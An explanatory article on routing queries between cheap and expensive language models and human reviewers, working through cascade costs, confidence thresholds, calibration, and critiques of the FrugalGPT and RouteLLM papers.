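# Routing queries between small models, large models and human reviewers: what the results show and what they leave unmeasured

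## How routers, cascades and escalation to people work

Query routing means choosing which language model should answer each question a service receives, or whether a person should. Services do this mainly to save money. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than the average word, and their best models cost far more per token than their cheapest. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, put GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. A later version listed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, still eighty times the price of Luna. Similar gaps existed in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared twelve commercial models in *FrugalGPT* and found fees that differed by up to two orders of magnitude.

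A business that sends every question to an expensive model overpays for the easy ones, but using only a cheap model means getting more of the hard ones wrong. Here, *small model* means the cheaper of the two and *large model* means the more expensive one, regardless of their size. The large model is usually more capable, though not on every question.

### Choosing before the answer or after it

A *router* reads the query and picks one model before any answer exists. In a *cascade*, the small model answers first, and a check accepts or rejects its answer. Only a rejected answer sends the query to the next stage, which may be a larger model or a person. Passing a query on in this way is called *escalation*. In their survey of the field, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) make the same distinction between routers and cascades, and add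 that working systems often combine them.

Neither of the field's two best-known systems, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, passes queries to a person, so their results contain no evidence about human reviewers. FrugalGPT is a cascade, which tries models in turn. If a query reaches the last model, the user gets that model's answer however doubtful it is. RouteLLM is a router, which Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, call "deliberately one-shot", meaning that exactly one model serves each query. People contribute to it only beforehand, through the preference votes used as training data. Confusingly, Chen and colleagues use the term "LLM router" for the part of FrugalGPT's cascade that selects the list of models.

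A router decides from the query alone, and a query can be a poor guide to its own difficulty. Elbakoury and colleagues contrast "Is this contract valid?", which is four words long but may need a lawyer, with the easy task of pulling every email address out of a long document. A one-step router also cannot revise its decision after the answer arrives, according to the review of earlier work in *RLCascadeRouter*.

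 What the operator gets in exchange is speed and a low bill: one answer per query, plus the small cost of the router itself.

A cascade has an answer to examine, and the operator pays for that. Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, write the cost of a query in a two-model cascade as

cost = small model + check + (large model, if the check rejects the small model's answer)

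So each escalated query costs two answers, one of which goes in the bin, and the user waits for both. If the check is free, the first stage pays for itself when the share of answers it keeps exceeds the ratio of the two prices, as Elbakoury and colleagues show. A small model at a twentieth of the large model's price has to settle more than one query in twenty. (With three or more stages this rule fails, because an answer accepted early can also save a call to some much dearer stage further on.)

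Checking the small model's answers can cancel the saving from using it. Yue and colleagues had the small model answer each question twenty times and measured how far the answers agreed. If the small model costs a twentieth as much as the large one, twenty samples cost about as much as one answer from the large model. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-4's output price was thirty times higher. On six sets of reasoning problems, the best variants averaged about 92.9% accuracy, against 93.1% for GPT-4 alone, at 40% of its cost. But the GPT-4 baseline used three samples per question, so the saving against a single GPT-4 answer was smaller.

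*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose which model comes next.

A cascade can use the first model's answer, which carries information that the query lacks, to decide whether to escalate. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, independently of each other. Splitting the queries between them in any proportion leaves accuracy at 50%. If the first model instead answers every query and a perfect check escalates exactly its mistakes, the second model corrects half of them and accuracy rises to 75%. Most tasks have no perfect check, but the example shows how much a cascade's accuracy depends on the check. A poor check can seem adequate. For example, when a small model extracts the account number, date and total from an invoice, software can confirm that all three fields are present and that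 the date is a real date, but the account number can still be wrong.

### Confidence scores and the option of not answering

Most checks use a *confidence score*, a number meant to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a separate scorer, as in FrugalGPT. If the score falls below a *threshold*, the query escalates.

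Some queries reach the last model and still score too low. The designer can have the system return the answer anyway or build in *abstention*, where the models give no answer and the case stays open or goes to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the models answer. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, so a coverage figure means little without the error rate on the answered cases.

Abstention is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, described a machine for reading characters damaged by bad printing or electrical noise, with a channel for each character and another for rejection. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rule for rejecting and the relation between rejection and error rates. *Learning with Rejection* studies the same trade-off and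 gives an example in which abstaining has the cost of transferring a caller from an automatic telephone system to a customer representative, a form of escalation to a person. Cascades developed separately, in computer vision. The face detector in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) discarded unpromising parts of an image early, concentrated its computation on the rest, and ran at 15 frames per second. Later stages could not recover a face that an early stage had discarded. Similarly, if a small model in a language-model cascade gives a wrong answer and the cascade accepts it, the query never reaches the larger models.

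### A thousand queries, worked through

An imaginary service, with invented prices and error rates, receives 1,000 queries. The small model costs $0.001 per query and would get 800 right. The large model costs $0.02 per query, and a human reviewer costs $2 per query.

| Stage | Queries received | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Queries escalated | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 1,000 | 700 | 35 | 300 | $1 |
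| Large model | 300 | 240 | 24 | 60 | $6 |
| People | 60 | 60 | 6 | none | $120 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 65 | | $127 |

The small model alone would have made 200 errors and cost $1. The cascade makes 65 errors and costs $127, of which $120 pays for human time on 6% of the queries. Coverage is 94%. The price gap between the two models is the usual reason for building such a system, but it barely affects the total cost once people are involved, because even a free large model would save only $6.

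An *accepted error* is a wrong answer whose confidence score clears the threshold, so no later model or person checks it. Of the 65 errors here, 59 are accepted errors, 35 from the small model and 24 from the large one, and the reviewers made the other six. If the reviewers never made a mistake, the total would fall only to 59. If the large model were perfect too, 35 errors would remain, more than half the original total, because no later stage checks the answers accepted from the small model.

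Those 35 errors are 5% of the 700 answers that the small model keeps and 17.5% of the 200 wrong answers that it produces. The second figure, the false-accept rate, measures how well the check catches wrong answers. The small model had also answered 135 of the 300 escalated queries correctly, and the operator paid for a second answer to each of them.

The distribution of errors across queries also matters. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that answers 99% of queries correctly, but the 1% it gets wrong are all the same kind of question about drug interactions. An operator aiming for 99% average quality would meet the target, even though everyone who asked that kind of question would get a wrong answer.

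### Moving the first threshold

To see what the threshold does, suppose that the small model's scorer produces only four different scores (still with invented figures):

| Confidence score | Queries | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| 0.88 | 200 | 175 | 25 |
| 0.67 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.23 | 150 | 35 | 115 |

A threshold of 0.8 keeps the top two rows, which gives the 700 answers and 35 errors of the original example. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the third row as well, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the first. With plausible error rates at the later stages, the whole cascade then looks like this, with the number of wrong answers in brackets:

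| First threshold | Small model keeps | Large model keeps | People answer | Total errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 850 (85) | 105 (14) | 45 (5) | 104 | $94 |
| 0.8 | 700 (35) | 240 (24) | 60 (6) | 65 | $127 |
| 0.9 | 500 (10) | 430 (30) | 70 (7) | 47 | $151 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 39 errors for $33, or about 85 cents each. Raising it again to 0.9 removes another 18 for $24, or about $1.33 each. The second step costs more per error because the small model had already answered most of the newly escalated queries correctly. In that step, the small model's accepted errors fall by 25, but the large model and the reviewers together make seven more because they handle more queries.

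Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. As they raised the threshold on agreement among the small model's answers, cost kept rising but accuracy levelled off for their better variants. They usually got the best balance between 0.5 and 0.6. They attribute this to the small model producing a few stray answers even to easy questions, so that a very strict threshold escalates those questions too. Whether $1.33 is worth paying to avoid an error depends on what the error would have cost, which may be far more in a medical service.

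Even at the strictest setting, the first stage accepts ten wrong answers. They have the same score as 490 right answers, and any threshold that escalated them would escalate everything.

### Calibration and AUROC

Two measures of a confidence score appear throughout this literature, and they are not interchangeable.

Confidence scores are *calibrated* when they match actual accuracy, so that nine in ten of the answers scored 0.9 are right. The four scores in the table are calibrated to within rounding. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. With 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, there are 160,000 pairs. The right answer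 scores higher in 133,475 of them and ties in 18,300, so the AUROC is 0.89.

If the four scores were changed to 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 and the answers stayed the same, the AUROC would still be 0.89, because the order would not change. But calibration would be terrible, since the answers in the bottom row would have a confidence score of 0.90 and be right only 23% of the time. An operator who trusted the scores and kept the threshold at 0.8 would accept all 1,000 answers without review, including 200 wrong ones. With a sample of queries with known answers, the operator could fix this simply by moving the threshold to 0.96, which would restore the original cascade exactly.

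The opposite failure, scores that are calibrated but don't separate right answers from wrong ones, has no such remedy. If every answer gets a score of 0.80 and 800 of the 1,000 are right, calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold either accepts everything or escalates everything. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a small model that is right 90% of the time, a large model that is right 99% of the time, and a router that predicts a 0.90 chance of the small model being right on every query. To reach 98% accuracy, the operator has to send about 89% of the traffic to the large model. With a 25-fold price gap, the bill is lower than that of sending everything to the large model by a factor of only 1.12.

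AUROC helps show whether a useful threshold exists, and calibration affects whether an operator can find it by taking the scores at face value. A cascade does not need good calibration everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.8 cut-off, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Where errors do harm, operators also need the error rate among accepted answers at the threshold in use. A high AUROC is not enough because it averages over all pairs of answers, while the accepted errors are the wrong answers near the top of the ranking.

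All of these figures hold for the queries on which they were measured. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the queries that designers tuned a system on and those it receives in use, which might involve a new product, another language, or a kind of patient missing from the test set. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the information in the input, sometimes no matter how much training data it has. The other is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence in its own output can reveal ambiguity. To detect novelty, designers often use a separate filter that compares the input with the training data before the model runs. A cascade that relies on confidence alone has no such filter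 and may well accept a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question.

This would be hard to notice in the imaginary service. If the mix of queries changed so that 105 of the small model's 700 accepted answers were wrong instead of 35, but the scores stayed the same, the system would still accept 700 answers and escalate 300. Sixty cases would still reach the reviewers, and the bill would still be $127. The operator would learn of the 70 additional errors only by having someone check a sample of the accepted answers.

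## FrugalGPT, an early cascade of commercial language models

*FrugalGPT* (Chen and colleagues) was posted in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 was released. It estimated that a small business using GPT-4 for customer service could pay over $21,000 a month, and it proposed three ways to cut that cost: shortening the prompts, replacing the expensive model with something cheaper (such as stored answers to earlier questions or a small model trained on the large one's output), and putting several models in a cascade. It tested only the cascade. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in December 2024 and later gave it a Featured Certification (TMLR 2025). The models originally tested are now outdated, but the design is still a good example of how a cascade works and what a figure like "98% cheaper" means.

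### The scorer

The cascade has three models, in the same order for every query. A separate scorer takes the query and the model's answer and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The first two stages each have their own threshold.

The scorer is DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-J, one of the smallest models in the cascade experiments, has 6 billion. Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of DistilBERT for each commercial model, using queries with known answers. The input was a query followed by that model's answer, and the label was whether the answer was right. Each version therefore learns which kinds of answer from one model, such as GPT-J or GPT-4, are likely to be right on one task.

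The journal version's description of the scorer can't be quite right. Chen and colleagues write that the scorer computes two numbers that add up to one and returns the larger, which can never be below 0.5, yet their own examples include scores of 0.13 and 0.17. Presumably the score is the number that stands for "correct". Under the rule as printed, an answer that the scorer rated as almost certainly wrong would get a high score and pass.

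### Choosing the models and thresholds under a budget

Someone still has to decide which three models to use, in what order, and with what thresholds. FrugalGPT treats this as an optimisation problem. Slightly simplified, it is:

maximise E[ r(a, f_z(q)) ] over the list of models and the thresholds τ

subject to E[ c_1(q) + … + c_z(q) ] ≤ b

where z is the first stage whose score g(q, f_z(q)) reaches its threshold τ_z

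Here q is a query, a is its correct answer, and f_i(q) is the answer from the model at stage i. The reward r measures how well the returned answer matches the correct one, and E is the average over all queries. The cost c_i(q) of one call is the prompt length times the input price, plus the answer length times the output price, plus any flat fee the provider charges. The costs are summed from stage 1 to stage z because the operator pays for rejected answers too. The goal is to find the cascade that gets the most answers right while keeping the average cost per query within the budget b.

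The formula treats all wrong answers alike, however much harm they do, and sets no limit on the share of accepted answers that may be wrong. The optimiser will accept some bad answers from a cheap model if the money saved pays for better answers elsewhere.

The 14 models in the journal version can form 2,184 ordered lists of three, and each list can have any combination of thresholds. Chen and colleagues show that finding the best cascade is NP-hard even if the scorers are perfect, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. To simplify the search, they consider only three possible successors to each model, the ones that most often get right the questions it gets wrong. This leaves at most 126 lists. For the thresholds, they divide the range of possible values into a coarse grid and approximate the results between grid points.

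### A cascade for gold headlines

The paper's main example is HEADLINES, a set of 10,000 news headlines about gold. The model classifies each headline by whether it reports the price going up, going down, staying neutral, or none of these. The prompt contains eight worked examples. GPT-4 alone cost $33.10, and Chen and colleagues gave FrugalGPT a budget of $6.50, about a fifth of that.

The optimiser chose a cascade of GPT-J, J1-L (a 7.5-billion-parameter model from AI21) and GPT-4, in that order. The cascade accepts GPT-J's answer if it scores above 0.96 and J1-L's if it scores above 0.37. In the journal version, 33.7% of the headlines reached J1-L and 16.6% reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. At GPT-4's average price per headline, the 16.6% that reached it cost about $5.50, which is most of the cascade's total cost.

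A headline about a broker upgrading its rating of the mining company Kinross Gold went through all three models. GPT-J and J1-L both answered "up", and the scorer gave their answers 0.17 and 0.13. GPT-4 then correctly answered "none", since the headline concerns the company's shares and not the gold price. The scorer correctly gave both wrong answers low scores, even though the two models agreed.

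The threshold of 0.37 looks strange because, if the scores were calibrated, the cascade would return some answers that were more likely wrong than right. In one of the paper's examples, it accepts an answer from J1-L that scored 0.44 and happened to be correct. This can be sensible on a budget, because querying GPT-4 costs money and it might do little better on the same headline. But a threshold that an optimiser picks in this way doesn't show whether an answer is safe to act on.

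### Where the 98% comes from

The cascade that saved 80% was also more accurate than GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also measured how little a cascade could cost while only matching the best single model on each task. The first three rows below come from the 2023 paper, and the journal version adds the other two.

| Dataset | Task | Best single model | Its cost | FrugalGPT's cost at equal accuracy | Saving |
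| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEADLINES | Direction of the gold price | GPT-4 | $33.1 | $0.6 | 98.3% |
| OVERRULING | Whether a sentence overrules an earlier case | GPT-4 | $9.7 | $2.6 | 73.3% |
| COQA | Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.5 | $29.6 | 59.2% |
| AGNEWS | Topic of a news story | GPT-4 | $64.6 | $15.9 | 75.4% |
| SCIQ | Science questions | GPT-3 | $132.4 | $63.1 | 52.3% |

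The paper's abstract reports a saving of "up to 98%", which is the figure for HEADLINES. The cascades save 52% and 59% on the two question-answering tasks. Across all five tasks, the best single models cost $312.3 in total and the cascades cost $111.8, a saving of 64%.

The cascade behind the HEADLINES figure can hardly have used GPT-4, because sixty cents would pay for GPT-4 answers to fewer than 2% of the headlines, even if none of it were spent on the other models. So on this task some very cheap models, with a scorer trained on thousands of labelled headlines, did as well as GPT-4 with eight examples in its prompt. The result shows more about the task than about dividing work between weak and strong models.

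A cascade can also match GPT-3's accuracy and still make many mistakes. The accuracy scale on the paper's COQA chart stops at 0.5, so a cascade that matches GPT-3 on that dataset gets at least about half the questions wrong by the paper's scoring.

The journal version partly tests how much of the saving depends on the trained scorer. Chen and colleagues built a simpler cascade without a scorer, in which GPT-J answers first and GPT-4 takes over if GPT-J gave its own words a low average probability. On HEADLINES, this cascade matched GPT-4 at 60% less cost, compared with more than 90% less for FrugalGPT. But FrugalGPT could also use a third model, so the comparison can't separate the scorer's contribution from that of the extra model.

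### A tenfold slip in the price table

The 2023 paper gives conflicting prices for GPT-4 input tokens. Its price table and introduction give $30 for 10 million, but the worked example behind the $21,000 monthly bill uses $0.03 per thousand, or $300 for 10 million.

The worked example is right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, lists prices of $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, or $30 and $60 per million. The journal version corrects the table's heading from 10 million tokens to 1 million and keeps the numbers. The costs and savings for the original three datasets are the same in both versions.

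The reported costs suggest that the error was confined to the heading. At $30 per million tokens, $33.10 buys about 1.1 million tokens. The test set was half of HEADLINES, or 5,000 headlines, so each query would have used about 220 tokens, which is about right for eight sample headlines and a ninth to classify. The misprinted price would imply 2,200 tokens per query, which is far too many for a prompt of that kind.

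(The journal version introduces a smaller slip of its own. Its introduction gives $300 and $1.50 as the cost of 10 million prompt tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. According to its own price table, those are the output prices, and the prompts would cost $100 and about 38 cents.)

### How a cascade can beat its best model

Adding weaker models to GPT-4 can make the system more accurate because the weaker models don't fail on exactly the same queries. GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of the headlines, and GPT-3 was right and GPT-4 wrong on 13% of all COQA questions. Chen and colleagues call this share the maximum performance improvement. On the headlines, always picking the better of GPT-4's and GPT-J's answers would gain about 6 percentage points over GPT-4 alone, and a real scorer achieves only part of that gain.

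The cascade also introduces new errors, because it accepts some answers from cheaper models that are wrong where GPT-4 would have been right. Its gain over GPT-4 is the number of GPT-4's errors it avoids minus the number of new errors it introduces. If the reported 1.5% means percentage points, the cascade gets 15 more headlines right out of every 1,000. It could have avoided 16 errors and introduced one, or avoided 40 and introduced 25, but the paper gives only the net figure. For someone who wants to replace GPT-4 where errors do harm, the new errors matter most, because they affect people whom GPT-4 would have served correctly.

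Some of GPT-4's answers may also have been wrongly marked as errors. The 2023 paper showcases the headline "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data", which the answer key marks as a falling price. GPT-4 gave a different answer. In market language, "off the lows" normally means that a price has risen from its lowest point. The journal version uses another headline, "Gold prices trade near 3-month high as Fed begins meeting", and the key again marks the price as falling. A scorer trained on thousands of these labels can learn the annotators' habits, while GPT-4 was given only eight examples. The labels were made carefully. For *Impact of News on the Commodity Market* (Sinha and Khandait, 2020), three specialists annotated the headlines independently, and agreement was high. Questionable labels may well be rare, but the accuracy gain they might help to explain is also small, at 1.5%.

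This effect may also be smaller with current models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither study measured how often a cheap model is right when an expensive one is wrong, so the evidence is indirect. If strong models tend to be wrong on the same questions, a cascade can still save money but is less likely to beat its best model.

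### What the figures rest on

All five tasks have short answers and an answer key. These make it possible to train the scorer, because each training example must be marked right or wrong. None of the results covers long answers that are partly right, such as a page of medical advice with one wrong sentence.

The scorer also needs a lot of labelled data, which could instead be used to train a small model to answer the question directly. Chen and colleagues compare FrugalGPT with single commercial models and with the simple threshold, but not with such a classifier. The datasets' creators had already built some. On HEADLINES, Sinha and Khandait's simplest classifier, which works from word frequencies, reached F1 scores of 0.92 for spotting "up" and 0.93 for "down". (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Their version of BERT reached 0.94 and 0.95. The accuracies in FrugalGPT's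 chart run up to about 0.88, but they are for a single four-way choice, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. On OVERRULING, *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) reports an F1 of 0.91 for a simple neural network and 0.96 for ordinary BERT. The paper calls this the easiest of its three legal tasks, because judges who overrule a case tend to use words like "overrule" and "disapprove". A small trained classifier may suit such a task better than a cascade of commercial models.

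Chen and colleagues list the need for labelled examples as a limitation, and add that these should come from the same or a similar distribution as the queries the cascade will receive. Their experiments meet this condition almost perfectly because they split each dataset at random. For example, Sinha and Khandait's collection contains "Dec. gold settles at $1,293.80/oz, up $8.80, or 0.7%" and a February headline with the same wording but different numbers. A random split will often put one headline of such a pair in the training half and the other in the test half.

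The journal version includes a test of distribution shift, in which Chen and colleagues trained the cascade on the original headlines and tested it on four sets with different proportions of the four labels. Accuracy stayed fairly steady, but all four sets were headlines about gold from the same collection, so the test doesn't measure performance on a new subject or style of writing. The supposed balance of the original data is also puzzling. With 25% for each label, 2,500 of the 10,000 headlines would be neutral, but Sinha and Khandait's full collection of 11,412 has only 523 in which the price held steady.

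The reported savings leave out the cost of training. Chen and colleagues call it a one-time upfront cost, worth paying if the operator will later process more queries than were used in training. To train a scorer for every model and compare the models, they needed every model's answers to the training half. For HEADLINES, GPT-4's answers to 5,000 training headlines would have cost about $33, and AI21's largest model, at a flat fee of half a cent per request, would have added $25. Together, these exceed the $32.50 that the cheapest cascade saved on the test half. Human labels are an additional cost, and for OVERRULING the annotators were attorneys.

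Prices have also changed. GPT-4 cost 150 times as much as GPT-J per input token, which matters a great deal when prompts are long and answers are one word. GPT-6 Astra's input price, listed in OpenAI's *Pricing*, is a third of GPT-4's. When Chen and colleagues reran FrugalGPT with 2024 models, they still found savings above 90% on two tasks. On HEADLINES, however, GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o at about a thirtieth of the price, so an operator could have saved a good deal by testing both and using only GPT-4o mini. Later studies, including *LLMRouterBench* (2026), have retested FrugalGPT on newer models.

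Finally, every result is an average, which can hide the difference between harmless and serious errors. On OVERRULING, FrugalGPT was 1% more accurate than GPT-4 at 73% less cost, but the paper does not report false alarms and missed overrulings separately. A lawyer checking whether a precedent still stands can dismiss a false alarm, but missing an overruling could mean relying on law that no longer holds. The mix of sentences is also artificial. Attorneys selected the overruling sentences and the rest are a random sample, whereas in practice fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, usually in a single sentence, according to Zheng and colleagues.

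Chen and colleagues also do not report how many wrong answers from GPT-J and J1-L the cascade accepted. They write that applications where errors are dangerous require "careful quantification of uncertainty" in the models' outputs. They leave that to future research, along with delay, fairness and privacy.

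## RouteLLM, a router trained on human preferences

FrugalGPT needs an answer from the small model before it can decide whether to use a larger one, and its scorer learns from answers marked right or wrong. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, tried to avoid both requirements with a router that reads only the query and learned mainly from votes that members of the public had cast on a chatbot website. The group, from UC Berkeley and the companies Anyscale and Canva, released its code and data in July 2024 and presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The main experiments used Mixtral 8x7B as the small model and GPT-4 Turbo ("GPT-4" below) as the large one. Both models are now obsolete, but the method is still the usual reference point for routers of this kind, and Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, call it the most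 prominent one based on preference data.

### Three sources of labels

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public site that the research organisation LMSYS ran at the time. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for the better answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people.

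Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 of these votes. They held out 5,000 for validation and dropped very short prompts, which left about 65,000 comparisons among 64 models. Any given pair of models accounted for fewer than one in a thousand of these comparisons, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and treated the top two tiers as "large" and the third as "small". A vote for GPT-4 over Llama 2 70B then also counts as evidence about GPT-4 and Mixtral. For each comparison, they kept the query and the winner and discarded the answers.

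The second source is GPT-4. Ong and colleagues took queries from Nectar, a public collection that already contained GPT-4's answers, generated Mixtral's answers to the same queries, and had GPT-4 judge them. This gave about 120,000 labels for roughly $700. *Building an LLM Router for High-Quality and Cost-Effective Responses* (Almahairi, 2024) explains that GPT-4 gives Mixtral's answer one to five stars, using its own earlier answer as the reference. The method assumes that GPT-4's answer always deserves five stars. Four or five stars mean Mixtral is good enough for the query.

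One of the few rows that Almahairi prints shows how this can go wrong. The task seems to be to decide whether "station" is the longest word in a sentence. GPT-4 had answered yes and Mixtral answered no, but GPT-4 still gave Mixtral five stars. Either GPT-4's reference answer was wrong or Mixtral got full marks for a wrong answer.

The third source is about 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The labels come from checking each model's choice against the answer key. These questions make up less than 2% of the training data, and they are the only part that directly records whether an answer was correct.

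### A probability and a threshold

From these labels the router learns to estimate P(large wins | q), the probability that the large model's answer to query q would beat the small model's. The rule is then

send q to the large model if P(large wins | q) ≥ α, otherwise to the small model

where α is the threshold. It works the other way round from a cascade's threshold on confidence: a high score means the query goes to the large model, so raising α saves money.

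The router's probabilities are not reliable as literal estimates. According to the README of LMSYS's *RouteLLM* software, sending half of the Arena's queries to GPT-4 takes a threshold of 0.116 with the recommended router, so the router gave GPT-4 less than a 12% chance of winning on the other half. Arena visitors preferred GPT-4 more often than that. A December 2023 leaderboard, reproduced in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), rates GPT-4 Turbo at 1243 and Mixtral at 1121. Under the usual Elo formula, that 122-point gap means GPT-4 Turbo wins about two votes in three, with ties counted as half.

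The GPT-4 labels probably explain much of the difference. Almahairi balanced the 109,101 training rows so that both kinds of label were equally common, which left 29,504 rows. If the balancing only discarded surplus rows of the more common kind, GPT-4 had given four or five stars to about 86% of Mixtral's answers. A router trained on such labels will predict that GPT-4 rarely wins.

LMSYS advises operators to choose the share of queries that should go to the large model, then find the threshold that produces this share on a sample of their own traffic. This controls spending, but the operator still doesn't know the error rate.

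### Four routers

Ong and colleagues built four versions of the router. *Similarity-weighted ranking* needs no training in advance. When a query arrives, it compares the query with every one in the training data and gives similar ones more weight, up to ten times as much as unrelated ones. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind the Arena leaderboard, in which each side has a strength ξ and

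P(large wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_small − ξ_large))

(The paper prints the two strengths the other way round, which would make a stronger model less likely to win. Chiang and colleagues have the signs right.)

Two others are language models that read the query and output a probability. One is a *BERT classifier*, and the other is a *causal LLM classifier* built on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

The fourth, *matrix factorisation*, did best on the headline test, and LMSYS recommends it. The idea comes from recommendation systems, which guess how a viewer would rate an unseen film from the ratings that they already have. Here the table has a row for each model and a column for each query, and almost every cell is empty. The router fills a cell with a score δ(M, q) for how well model M would answer query q:

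δ(M, q) = w · (v_M ⊙ x_q), where x_q = Wᵀe_q + b

The vector e_q is an embedding of the query, a list of numbers from an OpenAI model that places texts with similar meanings close together. W and b convert it into a shorter list of features, x_q. Each model has its own list v_M of the same length, which the router learns. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and w gives the weight of each entry in the final sum. The probability that the large model L beats the small model S is then

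P(large wins | q) = σ( δ(L, q) − δ(S, q) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability.

In an invented case with two features, both weighted 1, the large model's list is (0.9, 0.8) and the small model's is (0.3, 0.7), so the large model is much better on the first feature and slightly better on the second. A query with features (2, 1) scores 2.6 for the large model and 1.3 for the small one. The difference is 1.3, and σ(1.3) is 0.79. A query with features (0.2, 1) scores 0.98 and 0.76. The difference is 0.22, and σ(0.22) is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the first query goes to the large model and the second to the small one.

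For a fixed pair of models, the router is a logistic regression on the query's embedding, because the difference between the two scores is w · ((v_L − v_S) ⊙ x_q) and only x_q varies. It therefore separates queries with a single flat boundary in the embedding space. Embeddings largely reflect what a text is about, which may partly explain why, as Kassem and colleagues later found, the router often selects models by topic instead of difficulty.

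All four routers are cheap to run. Similarity-weighted ranking is the most expensive at $39 per million requests, about 0.4% of the cost of GPT-4's answers. Matrix factorisation costs about $3 per million.

### How the paper measures success

The main measure is the share of the quality gap that the router recovers:

gap recovered = (router's score − small model's score) / (large model's score − small model's score)

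Sending every query to the small model recovers 0% of the performance gap between the two models, and sending every query to the large model recovers 100%. Ong and colleagues report the share of queries that must go to the large model to recover 50% or 80% of the gap. Their baseline is random routing, which recovers about half of the gap when it sends half of the queries to GPT-4.

RouteLLM reports results on three tests. MT Bench has 160 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. MMLU supplied 14,042 questions, separate from the 1,500 used in training, and GSM8K supplied over 1,000 school maths problems. The table shows the lowest share of GPT-4 calls that any of the four routers needed.

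| Test | Training data | Calls for half the gap | Calls for 80% of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT Bench | None (random routing) | 49.0% | 78.1% |
| | Arena votes | 25.3% | 59.0% |
| | Arena votes and GPT-4 labels | 13.4% | 31.3% |
| MMLU | None (random routing) | 50.1% | 79.9% |
| | Arena votes | 45.0% | 76.9% |
| | Arena votes and MMLU questions | 35.4% | 70.3% |
| GSM8K | None (random routing) | 50.0% | 80.1% |
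| | Arena votes | 53.6% | 82.1% |
| | Arena votes and GPT-4 labels | 33.6% | 63.3% |

Trained on Arena votes alone, the routers did little better than chance on MMLU, and all four did slightly worse than chance on GSM8K. Ong and colleagues put this down to distribution shift. Arena users mostly don't ask exam questions. When the researchers matched each test question to its most similar training query, the average similarity was 0.61 for MT Bench but only 0.48 for MMLU and 0.49 for GSM8K.

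With the 1,500 MMLU questions added to its training data, the router could close half the gap between the two models by sending 35% of queries to GPT-4, down from 45%. That is a large drop for so few examples. Unlike the votes, the added examples resemble the test questions and record whether an answer is correct, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

The routers also worked, without retraining, on model pairs they were not trained on. On MT Bench, the best router for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet needed to send 36% of calls to the stronger model to recover 80% of the performance gap, compared with 72% for random routing. For Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, the figures were 29% and 76%. This suggests that the routers had learned something general about which chat queries benefit from a better model. Ong and colleagues did not test these new pairs on MMLU or GSM8K, where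 the original results were much weaker.

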